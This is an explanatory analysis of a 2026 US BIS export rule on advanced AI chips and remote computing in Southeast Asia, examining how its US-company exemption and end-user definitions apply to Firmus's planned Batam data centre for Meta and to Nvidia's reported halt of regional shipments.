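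Sellers must also collect information on how a data centre checks its tenants, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows about a prohibited use. Firmus will therefore probably want to restrict whom Meta can serve from its machines. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that ban restricted use and resale and let the operator inspect, suspend or end the service. Firmus and Meta signed at least seven weeks before the rule came out, so their contract may need an amendment.

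### Why did the United States restrict these shipments?

BIS wants to stop two ways around its existing controls. Someone can ship chips legally to Malaysia and then move them to China, which BIS calls diversion. Or the chips can stay in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses them over the internet.

The second practice grew because American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but did not clearly stop them from renting. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers. BIS argues that large amounts of rented computing can help train models for cyberattacks and weapons development. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it described the rule as bringing remote access into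 line with the controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI, under an executive order.)

The argument about renting seems sound, if limited. A Chinese laboratory can do the same calculations with a chip in Johor as with one in Shanghai, so a ban on buying chips doesn't achieve much if renting them is easy. The five-country requirement is less targeted, because it also applies to an Australian company that buys chips for an American customer. The exemption for American companies solves part of that problem.

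### When is a shipment exempt?

An exporter doesn't need a licence to ship the chips to the five countries if either the party abroad that finally receives them (the ultimate consignee) or the party that finally uses them (the end user) has its head office in the United States or an ultimate parent that does. A Meta subsidiary in Singapore would qualify.

Firmus would not count as a US company, because Nvidia's stake is far too small to make Nvidia its parent company, and listing on Nasdaq would not move Firmus's head office to the United States.

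The exporter has to report each exempt transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. If Supermicro shipped racks to Meta in Batam on 10 March 2027, for example, the report would be due on 1 April. It would list the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, and the type, quantity and TPP of the chips. This record of where the chips should be would help BIS notice diversion later.

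The exemption gives different answers depending on how Firmus and Meta arrange the purchase:

| Case | Who receives the chips | Who uses them | Licence for Indonesia, Malaysia or Singapore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmus buys chips and rents them to Meta | Firmus | Meta | Unclear |
| Meta brings its own chips | Meta | Meta | No, if the exporter reports |
| Firmus buys chips for unsold capacity | Firmus | Nobody yet | Yes |

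### If Meta brings its own chips

The easiest case under the rule is one in which Meta buys the racks and has them delivered to its own subsidiary in a hall that Firmus runs. Meta would then be both the ultimate consignee and the end user.

Meta can easily afford to buy the chips itself. At the price Firmus apparently paid in Melbourne, the 45,000 or so GPUs in a 100-megawatt block would cost about US$3.4 billion, a tenth of Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. But this would be colocation instead of the rental Firmus announced, so Firmus would earn no rent from the chips.

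Putting Meta's name on the shipping documents would not be enough if Firmus still bought, received and owned the racks, because the consignee has to be the company that actually receives them. If Meta sold the chips to Firmus in Batam after five years, the sale would be a transfer within Indonesia to an Australian company, and it would need a licence if BIS still required one.

### If Firmus buys chips before it has a customer

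Firmus would receive the chips, and no American company would be waiting to use them. The exemption would not apply, so the seller would need a licence. BIS would also have less information for its decision than if Firmus could name a customer.

However, the licence requirement applies to shipping the chips, not ordering them, so Firmus can order chips for 2027 and look for American customers before the chips leave the factory. Finding such customers would help only if BIS treats companies that rent chips as end users.

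Nvidia, an American company, has reportedly promised to buy any unsold capacity, so Firmus could try to argue that Nvidia is the end user of that capacity. The argument looks weak, because Nvidia may never take the computing and would probably let other companies use much of what it did take.

The problem is most serious for the part of Batam that Firmus wants to rent to younger AI companies. Some of these may be American, but the exemption would not cover a start-up from Jakarta or Singapore.

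### If Firmus buys the chips and Meta rents them

Meta and Firmus have announced this kind of arrangement, which is the hardest case. Firmus is the ultimate consignee, so the exemption applies only if Meta is the end user.

US export regulations generally define an end user as the person abroad who receives an item and ultimately uses it. Firmus would receive the GPUs, but Meta would use them. Meta also might not count as being abroad if its engineers log in from California, though it could have a subsidiary in Singapore sign the contract and manage the work.

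BIS's comments on an older control give some support for treating Meta as the end user. Since 2023, sellers have needed a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" with its head office in China. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS wrote that this requirement covers chips in a data centre where a Chinese company is the exclusive or primary "remote end user", meaning it uses more than half of the total computing. If BIS regards a Chinese company that rents most of a data centre as a kind of end user, it could reasonably treat Meta the same way.

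But the same passage can be read against Meta. BIS was explaining that the older control had never been limited to ultimate consignees and end users, because the words "for an entity" are broader. BIS would not have needed those words if every large renter were already an ordinary end user. As law firms describe it, the exemption for American companies doesn't contain the phrase "for an entity". In its own summary, BIS wrote that the exemption covers chips "destined to" American companies, which suggests delivery more than rental.

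Even if BIS applied its 50 per cent test to the exemption, Meta might not pass. A 100-megawatt block would be 28 per cent of the 360-megawatt campus in Batam. Meta would need more than 180 megawatts, unless BIS counted each building as a separate data centre or considered only the racks reserved for Meta.

Older BIS opinions may not help Meta much, because the agency's view of renting computing capacity is clearly changing. In 2009 the agency concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that view, Meta would be buying a service from Firmus, not receiving an exported item. Wiley thinks the November rule narrows this position without overturning it. BIS now maintains that large rentals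 to Chinese companies have needed a licence since 2023, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

A January 2026 BIS rule on chip sales to China, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, also distinguishes between consignees and remote users. It makes the ultimate consignee responsible for screening remote access. This is consistent with Firmus being the consignee, but it leaves open whether remote users are end users.

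The rule for the United Arab Emirates is a more helpful comparison. In July 2026 BIS published a list of approved ultimate consignees and end users there, and Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) shows that Meta is on it. Holland & Knight say the Emirati exemption covers transactions that involve only approved companies. Firmus is not one of the AI companies on the list, so its involvement could make the deal ineligible for the exemption there. For Southeast Asia, BIS chose not to require every party to be American. One American party seems to be enough, as long as it is the consignee or the end user.

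The purpose of the five-country requirement doesn't settle the question either. A Chinese company could hardly use racks that Meta had reserved and was using around the clock, and Meta would soon notice if some of them disappeared. But Firmus would have physical control of the chips, and diversion starts with whoever has that control. If any American renter were enough, a smuggler could also set up a small American company, have it "rent" a data centre full of GPUs, and import them without a licence. BIS might prevent this by accepting only customers that rent whole machines for years, but it has not published such a test.

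Steptoe also asks whether BIS's view of primary users still allows Chinese companies to rent "bare-metal" servers, which are whole physical machines that the customer controls directly. If Meta rents its racks this way, as large customers often do, it looks much more like an end user than a company that buys a few hours on shared machines does.

Based on the wording alone, it seems slightly more likely that a renter would not qualify. A customer that has reserved a whole building of machines would have a better case, and BIS could reasonably decide either way.

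The company that ships the racks has to decide whether it needs a licence, and it could face penalties if it is wrong. Firmus or its supplier could ask BIS for a written opinion, or apply for a licence and name Meta as the customer. Because Meta is one of the largest American technology companies, the application should have a good chance on national security grounds, though BIS would still have to be satisfied with Indonesia or Malaysia as the destination.

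### Nvidia's halt

A week after the rule took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries the report, partners such as Dell and Supermicro had told buyers that Nvidia would not let the orders ship. The three sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. Nvidia declined to comment. The report came three days after Jensen Huang returned as chief executive.

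BIS requires licences for these shipments, except those to American consignees and end users, but has not banned them. Nvidia decided to stop shipping while it and its partners worked out how to comply. The report does not mention an exception for American buyers, so the halt may be stricter than the law. The report also leaves out Brazil, which is subject to the same licence requirement.

Nvidia has a good reason to be cautious. To use the exemption, its partners need to know which company will ultimately receive or use each rack and who owns that company. They also have to check every data centre's other customers because of the worldwide limit. They could hardly have done all this for every order in a week.

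Nvidia also has a strong reason to end the halt. It booked US$104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, up 72 per cent in a year. Some of that came from Taiwan and China, so sales to the four countries were smaller, but they were probably worth tens of billions of dollars. A permanent halt seems unlikely, at least for American customers, though Nvidia had not announced an end to the halt by early December.

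The halt affects Firmus even if Meta turns out to be the end user, because Nvidia can refuse to ship chips even when the law allows it. It doesn't affect the racks that Meta already uses in Melbourne. Australia is not one of the five countries, so Firmus's planned site in Tasmania is subject only to the worldwide limit.

The report also describes a deal that the rule was clearly meant to stop. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, had planned to lease advanced computing to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Some bankers stopped providing about US$500 million of credit for the project, and ByteDance might drop it. Meta's agreement with Firmus has no known Chinese customer, so its lenders have less reason to withdraw. They would still want assurance that the chips can be delivered.

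### Who has 90 days?

An executive at a cloud company told the Financial Times there was "sheer chaos in the region" because "there's this new rule but no guidance on execution". The executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence while a 90-day countdown was running.

The complaint about guidance seems fair. Companies have to guess whether a renter is an end user, and the rules for existing renters are also confusing in places. BIS exempts from the worldwide limit computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. But Katten noticed that BIS wrote elsewhere in the same document that data centres serving such systems could continue for 90 days and would then need a licence.

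An unusual drafting process may have contributed. BIS said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS must now issue licences under a rule it did not write, which could make it slower to explain what the rule means.

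Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the 90-day deadline is for data centres that were already giving restricted companies computing above the limit before the rule came out and want to continue. They have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The newspaper describes a deadline for cloud providers to get a licence by proving that they have no restricted users, but a provider with no such users doesn't need this licence.

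That period does not cover new shipments to Batam, because the five-country requirement applied from the first day. The February deadline applies to Firmus only if it already rents that much computing to a restricted company, and its two named customers are both American.

The exemption may change. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that President Trump recently spoke about possibly restricting data centres that American companies operate abroad. The firm could not tell whether his remarks would become policy. If they did, Meta might lose the option to bring its own chips to Batam, which is currently the clearest way to avoid the licence requirement.
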